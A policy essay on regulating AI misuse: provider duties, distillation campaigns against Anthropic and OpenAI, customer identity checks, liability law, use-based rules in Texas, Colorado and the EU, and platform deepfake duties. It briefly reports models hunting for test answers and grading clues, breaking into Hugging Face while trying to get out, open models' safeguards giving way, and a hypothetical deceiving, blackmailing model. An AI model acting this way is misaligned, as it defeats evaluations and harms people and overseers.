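According to Stout, a company that sells access learns about suspicious sign-ups, payments and requests much earlier than a regulator would, and it can also notice customers who hide their location behind proxy servers. Stout concludes that such companies may be the least-cost avoiders of misuse. Another argument is that if the government restricted open models while tolerating weak security at the laboratories, it would protect the laboratories from the competitive consequences of their own failures and give them less reason to fix those failures.

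Distillation is a convenient example for this argument because the provider is also the victim. Anthropic loses money when a rival copies its model, so it has a strong reason to look for the copying. When a customer uses a model to defraud pensioners, the provider is paid for every message and the pensioners suffer the loss. An independent company hosting an open-weight model has no secret to protect. Stout's reasoning about who can see the misuse applies to all of these companies, but not all of them have a commercial motive to act on it. That is a reason to impose a legal duty. Stout never specifies one, and expects better security and monitoring to "move faster than legislation".

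Stout also wants open models to run locally on billions of devices, where they could detect phishing and review security logs cheaply. This is a good use, but nobody will be able to police what attackers do with their own copies either.

### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows what a provider can detect. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but it reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

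That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a single account need not look unusual. Groups of accounts were easier to recognise. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. Across the campaigns, hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

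This evidence supports Stout's claim that the provider is best placed to notice misuse, since no regulator or rival had these records. It also suggests that providers may struggle to stop it. The laboratories bought access from commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The resellers also sent part of their traffic through other companies' clouds instead of Anthropic's own service.

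Anthropic responded by improving detection, tightening checks on the account types that resellers abused most (education, security research and start-ups), and sharing more technical evidence with other companies. But *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reported in September that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3, because the government's June directive had interrupted its release. If the agencies are right, Moonshot got past the improved defences very quickly.

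OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort to extract the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The earliest activity dated from the first week of July. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected more than 15,000 accounts to the campaign. OpenAI attributed part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

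By November OpenAI was suspending whole networks of accounts, thousands or tens of thousands in a week, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). A company that has to do this every week detects fraudulent accounts well but struggles to keep the same people from opening new ones. Identity checks at sign-up are meant to prevent them from doing so.

A provider can also reduce what a dishonest customer gains, without knowing who the customer is, by hiding the model's reasoning. 新智元 describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained one copy of a model on a stronger model's full private reasoning and another copy on the summaries and answers that customers normally see. The first copy generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, so hiding the reasoning gives some protection against customers who train their own models on the outputs. It doesn't protect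 victims of fraud, who are harmed by the ordinary answers.

The three agencies recommend that providers watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate. They also want model developers, clouds and resellers to compare records. The advisory does not require any of this. A House bill would have a federal standards agency write best practices, but these would also be voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

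### Cheap open models and resold access

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described misuse that harms people outside the AI industry. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post of 24 November, concerns attackers who use AI agents with software originally written for security testers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its explanation for the falling cost of such attacks, which is that the software is widely available and attackers have "combined [it] with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model.)

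Stout's proposal would help with the resellers, because every resold account exists at some provider, which could detect the resale much as Anthropic did. It would help less with the open models, but it would still help, because many people who use a large open model buy access from a host. That is far cheaper than renting eight or more chips around the clock.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the attack. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far through the network than the others, but an attacker can make about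 seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

The open models' own safeguards hardly slowed the researchers down. V4-Pro occasionally refused but complied after a few repeated requests. AISI and its American counterpart later found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or doing other offensive work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A company that hosts one of these models without adding its own filter therefore offers almost no protection, and a law could reasonably require it to add one.

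The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but its evidence supports only limited conclusions. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, their attacks were easy to detect, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. For many of these attacks, the least-cost avoider may be the organisation that failed to secure its network.

The evidence is also changing quickly. On 3 November, officials said experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). On 1 December, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with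 the same ability by next summer, so providers will be able to withhold it only until then.

### Rules on identifying customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, American providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records, and tell the government when a foreigner trained a large AI model that could be useful for malicious hacking. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* notes that the department could also restrict malicious actors' access to American clouds. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

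The rule would be poorly suited to dealing with misuse of hosted models. Its AI reporting duty covers training, but fraudsters and hackers mostly use models that somebody else trained. It would apply to services that let customers run software they choose, which describes a rented chip much better than a hosted model that returns text. A foreign fraud ring would have to identify itself to rent even one graphics card, but perhaps not to make heavy use of a hosted model.

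The proposed rule is more useful on resellers. According to *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, American providers would have to make sure that their foreign resellers ran adequate identity checks. The campaigns against Anthropic show that checking the first customer's identity achieves little if that customer then sells access to hundreds of people the provider hasn't checked.

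Identity checks on AI providers' customers would work better if providers also had to monitor how accounts are used. The same is true of banks, which have had to identify their customers for decades, yet criminals still launder money through accounts that other people opened for them.

Existing American rules on customers mostly concern China and chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes May 2025 guidance under which a company may need a licence to support a cloud it knows will train models for Chinese parties. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* noted at the time that without the AI Diffusion Rule, no export control would restrict renting out computing power as such. The November 2026 regulation on remote access has since changed that for large Chinese customers. A separate January 2025 rule introduced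 a customer vetting form for the chip supply chain, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Two older laws apply more broadly. American companies may not serve people under Treasury sanctions, so careful ones screen their customers' names. Federal law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to search for it. Legislators could similarly require AI providers to report serious crimes they discover, without requiring them to read everything their customers send and receive.

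### Who counts as the author of an answer?

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects online services from lawsuits that treat them as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider". This is why someone defamed on a social network can usually sue the post's author but not the network. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

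A hosted model's answer is hard to describe as somebody else's information because the provider's machines produced it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, though his remark wasn't a ruling.

A provider has some arguments for protection. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not if it only supplies a neutral tool. A customer who pastes in a defamatory article and asks for a shorter version has supplied the unlawful part, but a customer has not done so when the model invents a criminal conviction. An independent host could also argue that the developer, by training the model, is the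 real author of its output. But a company loses protection if it is responsible even "in part" for the content, which is a low bar, and the host chose the model, ran it and sold the answer.

European law reaches a similar result through different rules. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company isn't liable for illegal information that a customer stores with it, as long as the company doesn't know about the information or removes it promptly after finding out. The exemption covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", which includes a prompt or an uploaded file but generally not a generated answer. A cloud provider that only rents out servers has a much better claim to the exemption, even if its customer runs a model on them.

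The same Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they store. A cloud company that rents out hardware could cite this ban against a law requiring it to inspect its customers' work. A company that generates answers itself would find this harder.

Losing either protection wouldn't make a provider liable. A victim would still need a legal claim, and the usual one is negligence.

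### What a negligence claim would have to show

Suppose a man loses $40,000 to the fraud ring and sues the inference provider in an American court. He must show that the provider owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the loss, and that the law compensates for this kind of loss.

He may fail on the first point. American courts generally don't make a company protect strangers from criminals, though they sometimes do if the company's own conduct increased the danger. The last point is also difficult because many courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, though that rule wouldn't block a claim by a hospital patient injured during an AI-assisted cyberattack.

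To prove carelessness, he would need to show what the provider knew or should have noticed. The publications on distillation could help him, because Anthropic and the three agencies have explained how to recognise coordinated accounts. A provider that ignores forty customers sharing one payment card will find it harder to call the pattern undetectable. His case would be much stronger if someone had reported the accounts and the provider had left them running.

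The provider will dispute causation by arguing that the ring could have sent the same messages by running a model on its own graphics cards. Whether that is true depends on the ring, since many criminals would have given up or started later if they had to run a model themselves. The victim must also find out which model wrote the messages, using only the messages themselves. Unless providers have a duty to keep records, the evidence may no longer exist by the time he sues.

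He could allege instead that the provider knowingly helped the ring. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim against social networks that terrorists had used. The case arose under an anti-terrorism statute, but its reasoning favours any company that offers one service to everyone on the same terms and merely knows that some customers are criminals.

Courts have been more open to claims from a service's own users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother continue most of her suit over her son's suicide against Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google, which she said had contributed to the technology. The parties later agreed to settle. California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company missed warnings before its models attacked Hugging Face (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). That case is about a company's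 own tests, so it is unlikely to decide what duty a provider has to people its customers harm.

Congress could change these rules. A Senate draft would put a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and a House draft would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Another House bill would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). A law that names only developers would not cover an independent company that downloads an open model and sells access to it.

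At present, a provider faces little risk of liability to the victims of its customers' crimes unless it ignores a specific warning. A victim may be unable to hold any company responsible, even when several were careless. How courts should divide damages among those companies is a separate problem.

### Repositories that distribute weights

Section 230 and the EU's hosting exemption were written for services that store files other people upload, as repositories such as Hugging Face do. If someone uploads a model altered so that it no longer refuses requests, the uploader provided the information, and the repository's legal position is much like a video site's. The repository would lose that position if it also ran the model for visitors, because it would then be generating answers like any other provider. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal charges or most intellectual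 property claims.

The Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let people report illegal material. But a model altered to remove its safeguards is usually not illegal in itself, so a report about it may give a model repository no legal reason to remove it.

Removal also tends to come too late. Resilience's *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* describes a 17 GB model that was downloaded from Hugging Face three million times in three days. Many of those downloads were probably automatic or repeated, but removing the file on the fourth day would still have achieved very little. Legislators who want repositories to prevent harm would do better to require a short check before publication, limited to altered versions of the few most capable models. A repository could compare an upload with the original and ask the uploader what changed. Like delisting, the check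 would hinder casual wrongdoers more than determined ones.

### Privacy, small hosts and providers abroad

Anthropic traced fraudulent accounts to particular researchers by examining technical data about the accounts' requests. It had good reason to, but a provider could identify a journalist's source or a dissident in the same way, and a government could demand the records. A duty to verify customers' identities and keep payment records is a moderate intrusion, comparable to opening a bank account. Storing every prompt for years, if the law required it, would be a serious intrusion because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and the stored prompts would attract thieves.

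Automated detection also flags innocent customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones. If its detector catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags only one honest account in a thousand, the provider would suspend 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. About three in ten suspended accounts would be honest. Any duty to suspend accounts should therefore come with a quick appeal to a person.

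The three agencies' advice to subtly alter answers for suspected distillers is worse in this respect. A customer who loses an account at least knows it, but a wrongly suspected engineer might rely on a degraded answer and never find out.

Small hosts have a fair complaint about cost. According to the law firm's summary, the Commerce proposal required a written programme and checks on a customer's ultimate owners, which go beyond the information many companies now collect. If compliance cost $300,000 a year in staff and software, it would take 15 per cent of the revenue of a host that earns $2 million, but a negligible share of a large cloud provider's. Many small hosts would stop serving customers who are hard to verify, and those customers would move to the large clouds or to hosts that don't check.

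Some of those hosts are abroad. The cheapest model in AISI's comparison comes from DeepSeek, which sells access to it from China. An American or British law can't make DeepSeek check whether a customer in Manchester is a criminal. A government could block payments to DeepSeek or the service itself, but resellers already give users in China access to American models and could give Westerners access to Chinese ones. The duties would still cover American clouds, where, without them, an attacker can rent powerful hardware within minutes.

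Both the cost and the privacy problem would shrink if the duties applied only to models that customers couldn't easily run themselves. Requiring a passport from someone who wants to use an eight-billion-parameter model would achieve little, because that person can run it on a laptop. Hosts of the strongest trillion-parameter models could verify customers, add filters, keep records for a limited time and act on reports. A regulator would have to revise the boundary often because, as Resilience points out, future 17 GB models will be more capable than the one people can run at home today.

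## Rules on how AI is used

A use-based rule applies to what someone does with an AI system, regardless of the model inside it. A bank that uses software to refuse loans has the same duties whether it rents a hosted model or runs a small open one on its own server, so legislators don't have to revise the rule each time capable models get smaller. The approach appeals both to investors who want fewer rules and to consumer groups who want more, but they mean different things by it.

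### The case for leaving development alone

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) appeared on the website of a16z, a venture-capital firm that profits when the technology start-ups it funds do well. Perault argues that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it. For example, no single law covers how engineers build computers, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable. American lawmakers put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and instead regulated the browsers and websites built on them. Similarly, a murderer is guilty whatever the weapon, and no special legal regime dictates how to make hammers.

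Fraud and civil-rights violations are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. Perault thinks rules about the mathematics inside a model would not change whether a fraudster is liable, but would hurt start-ups that can't put dozens of lawyers and engineers on compliance. He accepts that enforcing existing law may take money. Prosecutors may need technical training, and agencies may need better ways to share what they know.

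Two well-known AI researchers had made similar arguments in 2024. Andrew Ng praised the Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews because it punishes the people behind the reviews and leaves model developers alone. Ng (2024), in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, points out that a model can't distinguish a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer who wants a fake one. Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), compared a model's creator to the developer of a web browser or word processor, who can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. He argued that if creators were liable for such harm, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make models. Howard wanted regulation of AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

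In a February 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article, deVadoss suggested sorting AI uses into tiers by risk and enforcing the rules through app stores, cloud companies and payment services.

Some existing laws already govern how AI is used. An essay in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still governs how AI tools handle patients' data. But old laws can leave gaps. HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't protect someone who describes their symptoms to an ordinary chatbot.

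Ng's argument about fake reviews is better than Perault's about hammers. A spammer and an honest customer send the same request, and only the website that publishes the review has much chance of telling them apart. The hammer comparison assumes its conclusion, because governments do regulate how companies make cars, medicines and aircraft, and the dispute is over whether AI belongs with those products or with hammers.

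### Conduct and use

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the case for entity-based rules, distinguished conduct-based law from use-based law in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (May 2024). Conduct-based law forbids acts such as fraud or theft whatever technology the offender uses, and legislators update it if AI makes a new crime possible. Use-based law sets separate rules for AI in settings such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. Ball favours conduct-based law and thinks people often confuse the two.

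Ball's example was a provision of the EU's AI Act that bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI had just shown its GPT-4o model guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera. Anyone may lawfully guess a person's mood from their face, so Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid software from doing it. One reason is scale, which laws written for human conduct never had to address. A supervisor can watch a few faces at a time, while a camera system could score a thousand workers every minute and keep the results.

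By this division, Perault and Ng mostly want conduct-based law. The ban on fake reviews, for example, covers even a reviewer who types every word by hand. Howard wants something closer to use-based law, such as a rule for AI in hospitals. That rule would give new duties to hospitals that have done nothing wrong, whereas conduct-based law hardly affects an honest business.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whose views Ball was criticising, had argued that regulating only "use" or "risk" often reaches much further than regulating the technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further and predicted that checking everyone's use of everything would lead to universal surveillance. Hammond replied to Ball that conduct-based law might well be better than Europe's approach, but that this was no argument against using compute thresholds to identify the frontier laboratories.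 He was right about the thresholds, because a country can prosecute fraudsters and supervise the laboratories at the same time.

Legislators can also write narrow use-based rules, aimed at one kind of product and a harm they have evidence of. *The Bottom-Up Case for Regulating AI Chatbots* (Loesel, 2026) compares two bills in Congress about children and chatbots. The GUARD Act would make every user of an AI companion prove their age, and would ban minors from using companions. The SAFE BOTs Act would instead govern how chatbots behave. A chatbot would have to tell minors that it is an AI, give details of crisis hotlines if they mention suicide, and suggest a break after three hours.

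Loesel prefers the second bill, partly because courts have struck down age limits on speech. But the bill also requires "reasonable policies" on minors' exposure to subjects such as gambling and alcohol. Loesel fears that this vague wording would lead cautious companies to filter content for minors, which would require them to check everyone's age after all.

### How a job advertisement becomes a high-risk decision

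The best-known example of a use-based rule that reached too far is Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that at least a dozen states had seen proposals with the same basic framework. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and "algorithmic impact assessments" for systems that made decisions that could materially affect consumers' access to jobs, banking, insurance, healthcare, education or similar services, or the terms they got.

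Employment was one of the bill's high-risk fields. Suppose a company advertises a bookkeeping job on a social network. The network's software chooses which users see the advertisement, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply, so the software affects their access to the job. By paying for the advertisement, the company has arguably used that software to make a decision. It would then have to assess the risks of another company's system, which it can't inspect. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the same might be true if the company asked a language model to help draft the job description. Employers could only hope that judges would reject these readings as absurd.

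The example is flawed because Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the employer as a small business, but by their own account the bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small, which can include companies with several hundred employees. A larger company, which posts many more jobs, would still have faced the problem.

Advertising can also cause harm. In 2022 Meta settled a suit in which the US Justice Department alleged that its system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race and sex, among other traits. A jobseeker cannot notice an advertisement that the software never showed them. The network is the company that can test for such a pattern, but HB 1709 would have required the employer to do much of the paperwork.

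Texas eventually passed a very different law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It doesn't require private employers to write impact assessments, but it forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, incite self-harm or crime, or cause certain other harms. A discriminatory effect alone doesn't prove intent, so an employer whose software accidentally screens out older applicants doesn't break this law, though it may break earlier ones. In Ball's terms, Texas gave up on regulating use and returned to regulating conduct.

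### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado got further with the broad approach, but its first law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators delayed it until 30 June after heavy criticism from industry (Lowenstein Sandler). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado's 2024 law covered "high-risk" AI systems and required companies to take active steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law replacing it drops this duty. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as a narrower one about transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI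 Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Consequential decisions are those about a job, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services.

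A hypothetical plumbing company in Denver with twelve employees gets 200 applications for a job, scores them with software, and interviews the top ten.

Before using the software, the company must tell applicants about it, which it can do with a prominent notice on its careers page. It then has 30 days to send the other 190 a plain description of the decision, the software's part in it, and their rights. Each of them can find out how to correct false personal data, though not the score itself, and can ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply defer to the software. If 19 people ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the company will spend about ten hours. It may be able to refuse some requests, because it owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable",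 a phrase that nobody has yet tested in court. It must keep records for three years.

California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day but would probably not affect a company like this. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only businesses with at least about $28 million in revenue or a large trade in personal data, and only software that substantially replaces human judgement. Colorado's law has no exemption for small companies and also covers software that only assists a decision.

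Colorado's law, however, does not cover the job advertisement. It excludes advertising, marketing and search, as well as tools that people use only to draft or summarise material for human review. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. An employer who pastes 200 CVs into such a chatbot and asks for a ranking does intend it for a consequential decision, and so probably loses the exemption.

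Legislators left the meaning of "materially influence" partly to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January, the day the law takes effect. A draft from October would presume influence if the software's output was about the applicant, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. He has a point, because if a manager and a program each judge nine applicants in ten correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree about 82 per cent of the time even if the manager ignores the program.

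Without a presumption, though, the state would have to prove what the manager was thinking. The draft lets a company rebut the presumption with records of an independent review, which the company could easily create by having the manager write down an opinion before opening the score. The Chamber's complaint about timing is harder to answer. It asked for at least a year to comply after the final rules come out, but the attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Three advocacy groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules around the same time.

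Rejected applicants can't sue under the new law, although they keep their rights under anti-discrimination law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one extra employee's time. Perault's point about enforcement capacity applies here too. The plumbing company may well comply on its lawyer's advice, but the department is unlikely to inspect it.

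### Europe's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act goes further than Colorado's law. Stand-alone systems can be "high-risk" in fields including employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An organisation that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, and some private organisations such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The provider has heavier duties, including risk management and technical documentation.

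These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because they leave the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place and only give the EU more time.

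| Step in hiring | Texas HB 1709, as Ball and Ramakrishnan read it | Colorado, from January 2027 | EU, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A social network picks who sees the advertisement | Plausibly covered | Excluded as advertising | High-risk if the system is meant to target job advertisements |
| A language model drafts the job description | Possibly covered | Excluded | Normally not high-risk |
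| Software ranks the applicants | Covered | Covered if the ranking affects the outcome | High-risk |

European legislators deliberately included job advertisements in the Act. But it defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, which fits a social network running its own advertising software much better than an employer who buys ad space. The EU's rule therefore mostly avoids the absurd result that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in the Texas bill.

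### Who carries the burden

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect use-based rules to be more burdensome than rules for developers because they bind far more people. The United States has five to ten frontier developers and a vast number of employers, landlords and lenders. Under a bill like HB 1709, those businesses would have had to answer technical questions that even an AI researcher might be unable to answer. Some would have given up on AI, and in others senior managers would have taken control of every decision to use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who found that economies gain from general-purpose technologies mainly when many people try them out in their own work. They also worry that a rule about the right way to use AI will write today's habits into law and make better ones illegal.

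Some harms occur only where people use the system, so the number of businesses affected can't by itself determine where to regulate. A safety test for biological weapons doesn't help an applicant rejected because of a faulty score, and the scoring software may not contain a frontier model at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude such specialised systems from their own proposal, and they accept that impact assessments may be reasonable when an insurer or bank uses AI to decide a claim or a loan. They mainly object to defining "decision" so broadly that it includes every small step leading to one. Colorado's exclusions address much of that objection, but they leave discriminatory advertising to older laws.

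### Dangers that appear before anyone uses the model

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest case for use-based rules, because no customer had used the models. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how the models looked online for the answers to a set of hacking problems, and then for clues about how the researchers were grading them. Nobody was monitoring the models as they kept trying to get out. Faulty experiments also led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and the paper cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research.

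Existing law covers such events only in part. Neely (2026), in *AI regulation*, a short post by an Australian business adviser, says that computer misuse, negligence and disclosure duties already apply to AI agents without amendment. Hugging Face has lawyers and detailed records, so it could bring a much stronger negligence claim than a defrauded pensioner could. But American computer-crime law generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in. Negligence law requires a victim with a loss, so it does not cover an escape that harms nobody, even if a later escape might cause harm.

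A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators should rely on continuous evaluation in the real world, because tests before release can't anticipate every task, setting and tool, including tools that don't exist yet. This is a sound argument against treating a test as permanent proof of safety. But continuous evaluation doesn't help with a model that causes damage before release, unless the regulator also evaluates what happens inside the laboratory.

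Defenders of use-based rules could reasonably argue that a company testing an agent is using it and should have a deployer's duties. Current laws mostly don't treat testing this way. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and Colorado's law doesn't treat companies as developers if they build software purely for research. Legislators could remove such exemptions for the most capable models, but they would then, in effect, be regulating development.

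Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related problem. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and its users would have little chance of detecting the deception. If the model then blackmailed or defrauded those users, a rule requiring users to prevent harm would place that duty on the victims.

### Offenders whom the law can't find

Conduct-based law depends on catching the people who break it. According to another essay in Tech Policy Press, licence terms don't deter hostile states, militaries and scammers who already operate outside the law. The same is true of most rules on use. Suppose the fraud ring with 2,000 fake accounts makes $3 million a year and has a one in a hundred chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $300 million to make the fraud unprofitable on average, and the ring couldn't pay it.

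Perault's answer would be better enforcement. If trained investigators raised the chance of capture to one in ten, the necessary fine would fall to $30 million, and the threat of prison would also be a stronger deterrent. But investigators can't do much if the ring works from a country that won't cooperate.

The intermediaries that deVadoss proposes to use are easier to find. An app store can remove the ring's marketing tool, and a cloud company can close its account, but the ring can manage without either by running a small model on its own graphics card. It still has to collect money from its victims, so payment services are a better place to stop this kind of fraud than any company that handles the model. Blocking payments works the same way if a person wrote the messages. British banks have had to refund many victims of fraudulent transfers since October 2024, which gives them a good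 reason to look for suspicious accounts. A ring that takes payment in cryptocurrency is harder to stop.

Defenders of these rules can rightly point out that rules for developers don't stop ordinary fraud either, because capable models are already free to download. But penalties won't deter someone who plans to release an engineered virus and is willing to die or works for a government, and courts can't compensate the people the virus kills. A control on a new and more dangerous model might at least delay such an attacker.

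Rules on use can still help by applying to the organisations that attackers are likely to target. Even if a regulator can't find a hacker, it can require hospitals and electricity companies to fix known weaknesses and maintain working backups. Critical infrastructure was on Howard's list of high-risk uses because of what AI might do when the operator runs it, but the operator needs much the same defences against AI run by somebody else.

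## What social platforms must do about harmful AI content

The person who made a fake nude of a classmate may be anonymous, but authorities can find the social network showing it, and the network can delete it. Legislators have given platforms three main duties: to remove material after someone reports it, to assess and reduce the risks of their own services, and to show users where an image came from.

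Sexual deepfakes are a good test of all three. They are realistic fake images or videos of a real person naked or in a sexual act. Few people defend them, and whether the person consented is usually a question of fact. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks what regulators can hope to achieve against more contested content if they fail on sexual images of children, which are the most clearly illegal.

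### Removal after notice

The main American law, Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or fake, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. The victim must sign the request, identify the image, state in good faith that they did not consent to its publication, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

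The duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content. It exempts email, broadband providers and sites that mostly publish material they chose themselves. The FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, began enforcing the duty in May 2026 and soon sent warning letters to a dozen websites. A breach counts as a violation of a consumer protection rule, and the agency can currently seek about $53,000 per violation.

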